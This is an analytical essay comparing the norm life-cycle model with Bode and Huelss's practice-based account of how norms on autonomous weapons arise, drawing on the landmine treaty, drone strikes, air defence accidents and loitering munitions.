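# How norms on autonomous weapons arise: the practice-based account and the norm life-cycle model

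## The norm life-cycle model and the debate on autonomous weapons

Norms on autonomous weapons are shared understandings about whether, and within what limits, a military may let a machine choose and attack targets. States have not agreed on a treaty about such weapons, and scholars of international relations disagree about how norms on them arise. The American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the older account, the norm life-cycle model, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In their model, advocates persuade some states to adopt a new standard, those states bring others along, and eventually everyone takes the standard for granted. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Bode and Huelss object that militaries also make norms by developing, testing and using weapons, without any public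 debate. How fair that objection is depends on how the older model explains the origin of norms and how large a role it already gives to habit.

### Norms, weapons and human control

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It may be written law or an unwritten expectation, and it need not be good. Slavery, for example, rested on a norm because slaveholders and many other people thought it proper. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications it prompts. When the United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines, since without one the United States would have had no need to explain itself. They deliberately distinguish norms from behaviour, because if compliance were the proof that a norm exists, nobody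 could ask whether norms change what states do.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its crew decides on each strike. People in the field often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop has no part in the decision. Governments define autonomy differently. The definition above is close to the American one, while the British definition that Bode and Huelss quote reserves "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excludes the weapons likely to appear soonest.

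The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to the British government's promise that weapons would always remain under human control. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that going from an aircraft that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data was "only a small technical step", and that such an attack could be legal. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" was too weak, since some person always sets the parameters of a mission. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. At a minimum, it wanted the operator to have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a person to take a positive action to begin the attack; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack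 to be accountable for the outcome.

Others who used the phrase "meaningful human control" soon dropped the words about individual attacks. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists what people then took the phrase to cover: the weapon system as a whole, its critical functions, or each attack. A commander who approves a weapon for a week's use in an area might have meaningful control over the system as a whole but not over each attack. States still disagree about what counts as enough control.

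States have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) lists 128 states parties to the convention. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In December 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems. By November 2026 they had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations with Article 36 among its founders, has pressed for a treaty since its launch in London in April 2013.

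### Three stages and a tipping point

When Finnemore and Sikkink wrote, scholars in their field could explain order better than change. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, had shown that states follow standards of appropriateness but had said little about where new standards come from. Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed the existing research, took most of their illustrations from women's suffrage and the laws of war, and found a recurring sequence. A norm emerges, it "cascades" through the society of states, and states internalise it. The actors and their motives differ at each stage.

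The actors in the first stage are norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such people's efforts to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea, which explain them better than self-interest does. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and much depends on what they call the problem. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they described it as mutilation and violence against women. They usually also have to overcome an older norm. Dunant's colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning.

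Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, either a body created for the cause or an existing institution that also has other purposes. The platform influences the norm. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted anti-poverty norms because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Non-governmental organisations can seldom coerce powerful states, so they supply information and find an audience for it. The norm must usually also be written into specific international rules before it can spread, although women's suffrage spread without this step.

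The tipping point between the first and second stages comes when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two hypotheses about what makes the mass critical. The first is that tipping rarely occurs before one third of all states have adopted the norm. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 opened the American campaign. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The second hypothesis is that tipping also depends on certain critical states, though not all of them have to agree. A state can be critical because the norm's purpose would fail without it, as a ban on a weapon would without the states that produce it, or because of its moral stature.

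Finnemore and Sikkink call both hypotheses tentative. When they wrote, nobody had explained why tipping happens or could predict when it would, so the one-third figure describes past cases and does not guarantee that a sixty-fifth state's signature will start a cascade. Early support for a ban on autonomous weapons fell short on both measures. Bode and Huelss count 22 states that had called for a ban by November 2017, none of them a major developer of these weapons.

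Past the tipping point, governments begin to adopt the norm even where no domestic movement demands it. Some scholars called this contagion, but Finnemore and Sikkink think that word is too passive. They describe a deliberate process of socialisation, in which leading states, international organisations and the original campaigners praise those who conform and censure those who do not, and sometimes also impose sanctions. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross committee helped states teach the rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Governments conform because they care about their standing. Approval abroad helps a government at home, because citizens judge it partly by what other countries say about it, and conforming shows that a state belongs. Leaders also want the esteem of others and their own self-esteem. The argument for this last motive rests on psychological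 research about individuals, which Finnemore and Sikkink concede is hard to apply to states.

Internalisation comes at the far end of the cascade. People comply almost automatically, without weighing whether to, so their motives matter little. For example, few people now debate whether medical staff should have immunity in war. Law, professions and bureaucracies keep the norm in place. Professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do the job. Doctors learn to put life above all else, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain strategic goals. As trained professionals fill government agencies and international organisations, policy comes to reflect their biases. Repetition also helps by turning compliance into habit.

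### The landmine ban, and five departures from it

The ban on anti-personnel mines is the most recent and fastest-moving of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples. The norm entrepreneurs were the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its allies, who used graphic images of injured bodies to mobilise support. Talks under the CCW had produced only modest limits because the states that used mines most could withhold consent, so the campaigners and a group of sympathetic governments left that forum. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, about a third of all states. France and Britain, both producers of mines, joined them in the middle of the year. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was influential, especially in Africa. The norm cascade continued even though the United States, which had backed the idea at first, refused the treaty.

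The article mistakenly reports that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December 1997. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Signature is a promise to proceed to ratification, so much of the legal commitment that the article treats as complete was still to come. The rush of late 1997 is also hard to read as proof of a threshold, because Canada had invited governments in October 1996 to return and sign within fourteen months, and some of the hurry may have come from that deadline.

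For a long time afterwards the norm looked secure, even among states outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) records that it refrained from using the banned mines apart from one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five parties left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

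Poland's explanation for its withdrawal, which the UN circulated as *Poland: Notification of Withdrawal* (2025), gives mixed evidence on whether these countries ever internalised the norm against mines. The government left "with deep regret", said that its "legal and moral restraint" gave hostile neighbours an advantage, and insisted that its values had not changed. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification, the norm still influenced the government, which would otherwise have had no need to express regret. By their description of internalisation, however, the norm was not internalised, because a government that weighs a norm against military need has stopped taking it for granted.

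A defender of the model can answer that the five had never got past the second stage. According to the dates in Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, all of them joined late, between 2003 and 2012, when membership was already normal for a European state, and perhaps they joined for the sake of their standing. That is plausible, but if analysts can tell that a state had internalised a norm only by waiting to see whether it leaves, internalisation does not explain why other states stay. It is safer to conclude that years of compliance in peacetime are weak evidence of internalisation, and that a norm can stop constraining a state when a threat makes compliance risky. The 1998 article partly allows for this, because in its account new norms compete with established ones, but it does not describe how a cascade could reverse.

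The departures look a little like a small norm cascade in reverse, though so far they are confined to one region. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty in a joint statement in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty over the same period and that 162 countries remain bound by it.

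### What the model says about origins, and what it concedes to routine

Finnemore and Sikkink write that "Norms do not appear out of thin air; they are actively built" by people with strong ideas about how their community ought to behave. Just before that sentence they are more careful, noting that little theoretical work had dealt with norm building and saying only that entrepreneurs and platforms "seem common" in the successful creation of most new norms. They were generalising from the studies available in 1998. Many of those studies were about campaigns, and cases such as suffrage and the Red Cross do begin with campaigners.

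"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" acknowledges part of this problem, noting that political scientists tend to ignore the most deeply internalised norms because nobody argues about them. But its own method of detecting norms, which is to look for justifications, has a similar bias. A standard that spreads through training courses or design choices may prompt no public justification until somebody challenges it, so a researcher using this method will find it late or miss it.

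Finnemore and Sikkink give routine a larger role than the outline of the three stages suggests. Habit and professional training appear in the last stage, as forces that consolidate a norm after a cascade, but in the first stage professions already filter which norms an organisation will promote. Their example of habit is European integration, where officials' joint work on technical tasks was supposed to produce trust, and trust in turn new identities and norms. From this they suggest that changes in procedure can lead to "gradual and inadvertent" convergence on norms, a process that needs no norm entrepreneur.

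They do not develop the suggestion. Neither of their main cases, suffrage and the laws of war, tests whether a norm can start in routine, without an earlier cascade. They do consider habit, but can fairly be criticised for placing it almost entirely at the end of a norm's life. A norm that began in the working routines of a profession, such as the military, would have no clear place in their first stage.

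## How practice is said to make norms

Bode and Huelss trace norms on autonomous weapons to military practices, which they define as patterned actions in a social context. Their 2018 article criticises a body of research that includes Finnemore and Sikkink's model and Nina Tannenwald's study of how states came to regard the use of nuclear weapons as forbidden. This research also includes a newer group of models from the mid-2000s. The best-known scholar in this group is the political scientist Antje Wiener, who holds that states keep arguing over what a norm means long after they have adopted it.

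### Two complaints about research on norms

Bode and Huelss argue that all these scholars look almost exclusively at public deliberation. Governments comprehensively regulated chemical and nuclear weapons only after armed forces had used them in the two world wars. Researchers have concentrated on the debates that followed and said less about how certain ways of using those weapons had come to seem proper. Bode and Huelss think Wiener's work has the same fault, because in her account a dispute over a norm still refers back to something states have put into words.

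That charge was too broad, because Wiener also counts conduct as a way of contesting a norm, for example when a government neglects the norm or acts against a particular reading of it. Bode and Huelss (2024) acknowledge this in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, but object that even this conduct takes place in some kind of public setting, where researchers can watch it. Their contrast had shifted from mainly debate versus practice in 2018 to public settings versus places that outsiders seldom see, such as those where engineers design weapons and crews learn to use them. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but evidence for it is harder to get.

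Bode and Huelss also criticise the kind of norm that scholars study. Tannenwald defines a norm as a standard of right or wrong, and Bode and Huelss call these fundamental norms. Examples are human rights and the public's expectation that somebody will answer for an unlawful killing. A procedural norm, by contrast, is a standard of what works or is proper inside an organisation. Armed forces value efficiency, obedience to orders and defeating the enemy, and an action can meet all of these standards without being morally right.

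Wiener had already sorted norms into fundamental norms, organising principles and standardised procedures. Each type is more specific than the one before it and provokes less ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss find the distinction useful but reject the hierarchy, in which procedures merely implement fundamental norms.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The US military has a standard method for estimating that harm, which Bode and Huelss mention in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022). In Wiener's hierarchy, such a method applies the rule. If Bode and Huelss are right, it can also shape the rule, because once officers treat any strike that passes the calculation as proportionate, the procedure has determined what proportionality means. They think a procedure may even be the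 more powerful kind of norm, because so few people outside the organisation argue about it.

### From operational advantage to accepted standard

Bode and Huelss describe their mechanism in separate parts, which can be arranged into a chain that starts with an operational advantage. A machine can process more sensor data than a person can. A weapon that must send data to a distant operator and wait for an order is slower than one that acts without orders, and an enemy can interfere with the link between weapon and operator. Cost is also a factor. Bode and Huelss cite an estimate that the US Department of Veterans Affairs spent $213 billion on medical and disability payments between 2001 and 2016, and machines do not need such payments.

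Because of such advantages, units adopt a way of working that leaves more to the machine, and they repeat it. Once it is widespread, people in the organisation start to regard it as the proper way to work, which makes it a procedural norm. An officer who once would have seemed careful for insisting on checking every target personally might now seem slow. Other militaries see the advantage, worry about falling behind and do the same.

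In the last step, the procedural norm changes how people understand a fundamental one. Bode and Huelss explain this with two terms from political science. People who follow a "logic of consequences" do what they expect to benefit them, while people who follow a "logic of appropriateness" do what is fitting for someone in their position. A method that militaries first chose for its benefits can later seem appropriate, and eventually the public may also see it as legitimate.

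Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of armed drones, which they treat as an earlier stage of the same development, though the drones are not autonomous weapons. The appeal of drones was the prospect of "surgical" strikes on suspected terrorists abroad at no risk to American troops. The strikes became routine, and their efficiency became a public argument for them. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets that the government considered a threat.

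The fundamental norms at stake governed when a state may use force abroad. The United States justified strikes on another country's territory partly by a test of whether that country was "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat itself. In their 2022 book, Bode and Huelss add that governments using drones offered competing interpretations of older standards such as imminence, which concerns how close an attack must be before a state may strike first in self-defence. They conclude that states agreed much less about the content of such standards than they had ten years earlier.

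The drone case supports the beginning of the chain better than the end. Approval among American voters does not show that other militaries have accepted the standard, and Bode and Huelss say in their 2018 article only that others can now potentially exploit the precedent. Drone strikes are also an awkward example of a norm that arose without debate, because a government that offers a legal test for its strikes is arguing in public. Bode and Huelss attribute much of the legal uncertainty to such justifications. They could answer that the arguments defended a routine that already existed, but even then practice and public argument would both have shaped the norm.

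Procedural norms do not always favour autonomy either. Armed forces depend on control, and officers disagree about handing it to software. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after investing heavily in them. Bode and Huelss also recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's warning of a nuclear attack as a false alarm. They expect the norms that favour autonomy to prevail, but they give no general way to tell which of two competing procedural norms will win, so their theory can explain the outcome afterwards but cannot predict it.

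### Why such practice is not customary law

International lawyers have long accepted that states can create law by what they repeatedly do. This customary international law binds states without a treaty, but only if the conduct is a general practice among states and states believe that the law requires or allows it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. According to Bode and Huelss, the practice of drone strikes met neither requirement. Autonomous weapons are even further from meeting them, because very few states develop the most advanced ones. The practice-based account therefore places the norms that such practices create in a separate category.

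Conduct can establish a status quo without creating law. Each routine strike makes it a little harder for other governments to object to the next one, or to the spread of the weapon. Bode and Huelss introduce their wider idea of a norm to capture this change, which someone looking only at treaties and customary law would miss.

### Silent norm-making, and the normal and the right

In the 2022 book, Bode and Huelss call the whole process "silent norm-making". While diplomats discuss what human control over weapons should mean, militaries that operate older systems have already established what quality of control is acceptable. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) finds that how militaries design such weapons, train people to use them and operate them reduces the human role in specific decisions to use force. The people involved have come to regard this reduced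 role as "appropriate" and "normal", and it has received little scrutiny in the Geneva talks.

"Normal" and "appropriate" differ in meaning, and much of the later theory depends on the difference. Normal behaviour is typical or average, while appropriate behaviour, in the moral sense, is what people hold to be right. Bode and Huelss draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished norms set by law from norms derived from an average, as with a bell curve. They argue that a norm can also arise from behaviour that has already become normal, whereas scholars usually assume that the norm comes first and makes the behaviour normal. In their account, when people and machines repeatedly work together in a certain way, the arrangement comes to seem normal, then acceptable, and perhaps desirable.

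Some of the practices said to shape norms begin with engineers. An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will apply force, such as a certain heat shape or radar signature. A broader profile misses fewer enemies but also fits more things that are not enemies. An engineer who sets an acceptable error rate therefore helps decide whom the weapon may hit, although the decision looks purely technical. In an interview for the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that the choices that determine human control are often made at the design stage, and that people can change only so much once a system is in use.

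Software can also determine which behaviour counts as normal or abnormal. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, searched phone metadata for patterns of movement that might point to terrorist activity. It wrongly flagged the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan as a suspect, apparently because his reporting trips produced an unusual pattern. Skynet's results could be used in choosing targets for drone strikes, though the programme did not make the decision to kill.

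A standard also has to belong to some group of people. In *Emergent Normativity* (2024), Bode uses the idea of communities of practice, groups whose members learn by working together what counts as doing the job well. The idea suits the theory because newcomers can pick up a standard that nobody states.

Much of this research came out of AutoNorms, a project Bode led at the University of Southern Denmark with European Research Council funding. It ran from August 2020 to July 2025 and covered China, Japan, Russia and the United States. *How practices make norms* (Bode 2024) is about how autonomous weapon systems shape and transform international norms on the use of force. According to the European Research Council, the researchers used company documents and interviews and checked different kinds of evidence against each other. A follow-up project, AutoPractices, which the Center for War Studies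 (2026) lists as running from June 2024 to December 2025, focused on practices that could strengthen human control.

### Objections and replies

The journal Open Research Europe, which published Bode and Huelss's 2024 essay, makes its reviewers' verdicts public. Two reviewers approved the essay and a third approved it with reservations. Other published doubts concern practice theory in general. Objections below without a named critic are ones a sceptic could raise and do not come from the literature.

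Regular behaviour is not always a norm. Suppose every air defence crew in an army lets the computer decide which incoming missile to engage first. The crews may think this is the proper way to work, or they may have no time for anything else. There is a norm only in the first case. According to the 2018 article, practices turn into procedural norms "when becoming widespread", but the behaviour is equally widespread in both cases. Lawyers separate a rule from a habit by looking for *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification cannot separate a norm from a habit if nobody puts the norm into words.

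Bode and Huelss reply that the normal and the normative are two aspects of the same thing, and that researchers can seldom separate them in a real case. This concedes most of the objection. A better answer would be that even an unspoken standard becomes visible when somebody departs from it, as when an instructor fails a trainee or an accident inquiry blames an operator for ignoring the computer. People don't reprimand a colleague for breaking a mere habit, so when they correct or punish a departure, they are upholding a standard, whether or not anyone has debated it in public.

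Other practice theorists also study moments of friction. Max Lesch compares three practice-based approaches to norms and argues that two of them, one derived from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and one built on communities of legal practice, give too much weight to structure. He prefers the third, based on the sociology of Luc Boltanski, which starts from situations of controversy. His criticism may also apply to Bode's use of communities of practice, since a theory of how newcomers absorb a standard does not by itself explain how they come to reject it.

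Pratt (2019), in *From norms to normative configurations*, proposes that researchers stop treating norms as separate units and instead study arrangements of interacting practices, which regulate particular actions, direct people towards certain values and leave openings for dispute. Researchers would then not have to say when a practice becomes a norm, but they would find it harder to say which standard had changed, and Bode and Huelss need to say that about human control. The wider field shares the problem, and Gadinger (2022), in *The Normativity of International Practices*, calls the normativity of practice one of its major research challenges.

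A theory of silent norms also risks being impossible to disprove, because its proponents can infer a norm whether officials defend a practice or say nothing about it. Bode and Huelss admit that the practices they study leave no record of statements, and recommend interviews and participant observation.

Such methods can test the theory only if researchers say in advance what would count against it. They could watch what the air defence crews do when they have time to spare. If the crews then take the decision back from the computer, they gave it up out of necessity and never came to think their smaller role was proper. If armies supervised the same weapon in very different ways and none of them thought the others' methods improper, there would be no shared international norm. Such tests are also limited by access. The AutoNorms team could observe less in Russia and China, so a lack of evidence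 from those countries proves little either way.

Finnemore and Sikkink's model already covers routine, which is a fair objection to the 2018 claim that older models consider almost nothing but deliberation. But routine in their model mostly keeps an existing norm in place, and Bode and Huelss want to know where the standard came from. A training course that passes on a norm established by campaigners looks much like one that creates a new norm, so a researcher has to trace the history of what the course teaches to tell them apart.

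The practice-based account helps to explain where the older norms that campaigners face come from. Bode and Huelss (2024) come close to treating practice as an earlier stage of the life cycle when they write of norms that first emerge in operational practice and become a subject of public debate later or never. Landmines are one of their examples. Armies used anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War, and public discussion began only in the 1970s. Through this use, armies came to treat mines as an ordinary weapon. Campaigners had to overturn that view to establish the ban in the 1997 treaty, so their norm did not grow out of the armies' norm.

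But practice does not always come first. Bode and Huelss record in their book that states banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational. In that case deliberation produced the norm, as the life-cycle model describes, and campaigners had little established use to overcome.

The two accounts conflict where states have agreed on a principle but not on its content. In a 2025 paper for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, Bode writes that a "sufficient" level of human control over the use of force has become a recognised principle in various international initiatives. The life-cycle model implies that advocates and governments will decide what counts as sufficient by arguing about it. Bode and Huelss's account implies that militaries have already decided much of this through the weapons they bought and the routines they taught, and that governments may endorse the resulting standard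 without ever having debated it.

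## The evidence from air defence, loitering munitions and AI targeting support

The most detailed evidence for the practice-based account comes from air defence, which militaries began to automate decades before diplomats met in Geneva. An air defence system detects aircraft, missiles or shells by radar, works out which are threats and fires at those. The operator is in the loop in manual mode and only on the loop in automatic mode, when the system can fire at anything that fits its programmed criteria.

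Speed was the main reason for automating air defence. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, navies feared that people could not react in time to missiles flying low over the water. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range, entered service in 1980. The think tank CNAS (2021) traces this automation back to the 1950s and the American air defence network SAGE. At first SAGE informed the operators who gave the orders, but later it could send updates directly to the units that fired.

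Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems, using manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets, think-tank reports and press coverage. Eleven work at close range, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated one or more of them, and 89 states have air defence systems of some kind. Where they could, Bode and Watts recorded how fast each system reacts in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough signs of how much the system leaves to the operator. Several of the close-range systems react in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at the same time.

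Such figures describe what the machines can do, but a crew may rarely or never use the automatic mode. The rules on when crews may fire are mostly secret, and Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. They studied how crews and machines work together by examining five failures in which air defence systems shot down three airliners and two friendly military aircraft.

### The Patriot in 2003

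In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three aircrew. Two of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged during the operation were therefore friendly aircraft.

A Patriot's computer sorts the objects on its radar by features such as flight profile and point of origin, and displays each as a symbol. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The crew queried the aircraft electronically to check whether it was friendly, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

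Most of the mistakes came before that minute. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The US Army knew that the classification was unreliable and that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in exercises. It kept promising that a technical fix was close instead of warning the crews.

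The Army trusted the Patriot partly because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Officially, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9 per cent. Between the wars the Army cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. According to the British Ministry of Defence, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

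A person did decide to fire, but had almost no other information to check the screen against. Automation was one of several causes, and the inquiry also listed the Tornado's own identification equipment, the orders in force and the battery's separation from the wider network. If the aircraft had identified itself correctly, the same crew using the same software might have let it pass.

### What the operators lacked

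Bode and Watts trace such failures to several overlapping problems, which Bode (2025) reduces to three in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. The first is poor situational awareness. Someone who only monitors a system has little to do for long periods and must then suddenly judge an unusual event. Researchers at the US Army's laboratory identified lapses of vigilance as a key factor in the Patriot incidents. The second is complexity. The Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code, and its operators cannot follow how it arrives at a classification. The third is lack of time, which can leave operators with only a brief chance to veto an attack instead of the power to approve it.

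Operators can also trust a system too little. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had appeared on its radar only four minutes earlier. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge, and the old number now belonged to a navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data but held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat plane.

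Bode and Watts use these cases to derive three conditions for meaningful human control at the moment of attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation around the target; and they must be able to question the system's output, which requires other sources of information. Besides meeting these conditions, operators must be able to stop the attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have done so, but met none of the three conditions.

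The other two airliners fit the argument less well. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it, and the crew probably took the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Nobody has established which mode the Buk was in. A crew with so little information could have made the same mistake with a much less automated weapon.

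On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence system shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The crew had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire and could not reach their superiors. Iranian officials said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. As Bode and Watts acknowledge, this suggests that the system was in manual mode, because its software would have been very unlikely to confuse the two. The operator clearly lacked time and situational awareness, but automation may not have been the reason.

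### From little control to an accepted standard

The failures show that some operators had little control. For this to be a norm, militaries must also think it appropriate, which the failures do not show. Bode and Watts infer that militaries do think so from what states did afterwards. Specialists in how people work with machines had long warned about such problems, yet states kept the systems, automated them further and sold them to more countries. Official explanations tended to blame the people involved. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran Air disaster, for example, reported that Aegis had "performed as designed". But keeping a flawed weapon is weak evidence that a state approves of little human control when the alternative is to have no defence against missiles.

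American law provides better evidence. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal fire, but it doesn't define the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, writes that a "warm body" at the control station is enough to meet the requirement. If Hawley is right, lawmakers set a principle and the Army's routine determined how little it required, as the practice-based account predicts. However, this is one expert's judgement about one country.

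Some governments and campaigners have also defended such systems openly. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, said that people find the targets in every system except a few defensive ones, such as Phalanx, and that even there a person must authorise firing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control. Bode and Watts think this overlooks how little the systems' operators can do. But the Campaign's reasons were that the systems work within tight limits, shoot at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Someone who accepts six seconds of supervision for a gun that fires at missiles need not accept it for an attack on people.

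The changes militaries made after the accidents count against the inference. The US Navy's response to the Iran Air disaster included seven years of research and a redesign of the Aegis displays. After the 2003 incidents, Patriot crews had to obtain specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since ballistic missiles leave crews no time to ask. A military that gives up so much of a weapon's usefulness to add another human decision has not simply accepted a smaller human role. Bode and Watts reply that no state reconsidered automation itself and that the crews' training hardly changed. That is true, but it shows only that the correction was incomplete. The new rule changed who could authorise an attack but did little to improve operators' understanding of the machine.

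The choice of cases is a further weakness. All five are failures, and Bode and Watts do not compare them with engagements in which operators correctly overruled a system, or with how often crews err without automation. They had a practical reason to study failures. Bode told the European Research Council that such crises had often led to more reports on how the systems worked. The cases are therefore good evidence of how control can fail, but not of how often it does. They also reveal little about what crews consider proper in routine operations. The secret manuals and firing rules would be better evidence of that than manufacturers' brochures.

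This evidence makes it likely that some armed forces treat nominal supervision as sufficient against fast missiles. It does not establish a general norm about the use of force, which would require evidence from offensive weapons.

### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it and explodes. Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which at least 16 states have acquired. Manufacturers designed the earliest ones to destroy radars, but 14 of the 24 can target people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated urban areas.

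The models for use against people and armoured vehicles can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A range of 50 kilometres puts almost 8,000 square kilometres within reach, but a commander can confine a mission to a much smaller area. Civilians can enter the target area between launch and strike.

Most manufacturers say that an operator approves each strike and can call it off, but many models appear to have a latent ability to find and attack targets without approval. It is hard to establish whether militaries use this ability. Many experts regard the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, as an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear whether any military has used it in an autonomous mode. Heller (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about two drones from the war in Ukraine, the Lancet and the Punisher, because a person normally supervises both.

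The Turkish Kargu-2 is the best-known disputed case. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully controls its missions, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". But Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes. STM was trying to persuade buyers in the first case and critics in the second, so neither the advertising nor the denial settles what happened in Libya.

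By Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification, STM acknowledged a norm that there should be an operator when it defended itself by insisting on one. Bode and Watts also write that militaries accept the human-in-the-loop principle for these weapons, and they want states to strengthen it. If practice has lowered a standard here, it is the one for how much the operator must know and do.

The war in Ukraine may be weakening even the requirement for an operator's approval. In October 2022 the Ukrainian lieutenant colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that Ukraine was already conducting fully robotic operations without human intervention. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites press reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian loitering munitions use force without human approval in the last stage of an attack. Such a weapon might only be following a target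 that an operator has already chosen. It would be an autonomous weapon only if it chose the target itself. In April 2026 Bode told the European Research Council that militaries had come to use such systems much more in recent years, and mentioned the war involving Iran as well as Ukraine.

### Limits set before launch

Bode and Watts assume that control depends heavily on what a person can do during an attack. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) disagrees, arguing that a commander who restricts where and when a weapon operates and what it may hit can have meaningful control over it, even if nobody supervises it after launch. People control a thermostat in the same way, by choosing the temperature and leaving the device to maintain it.

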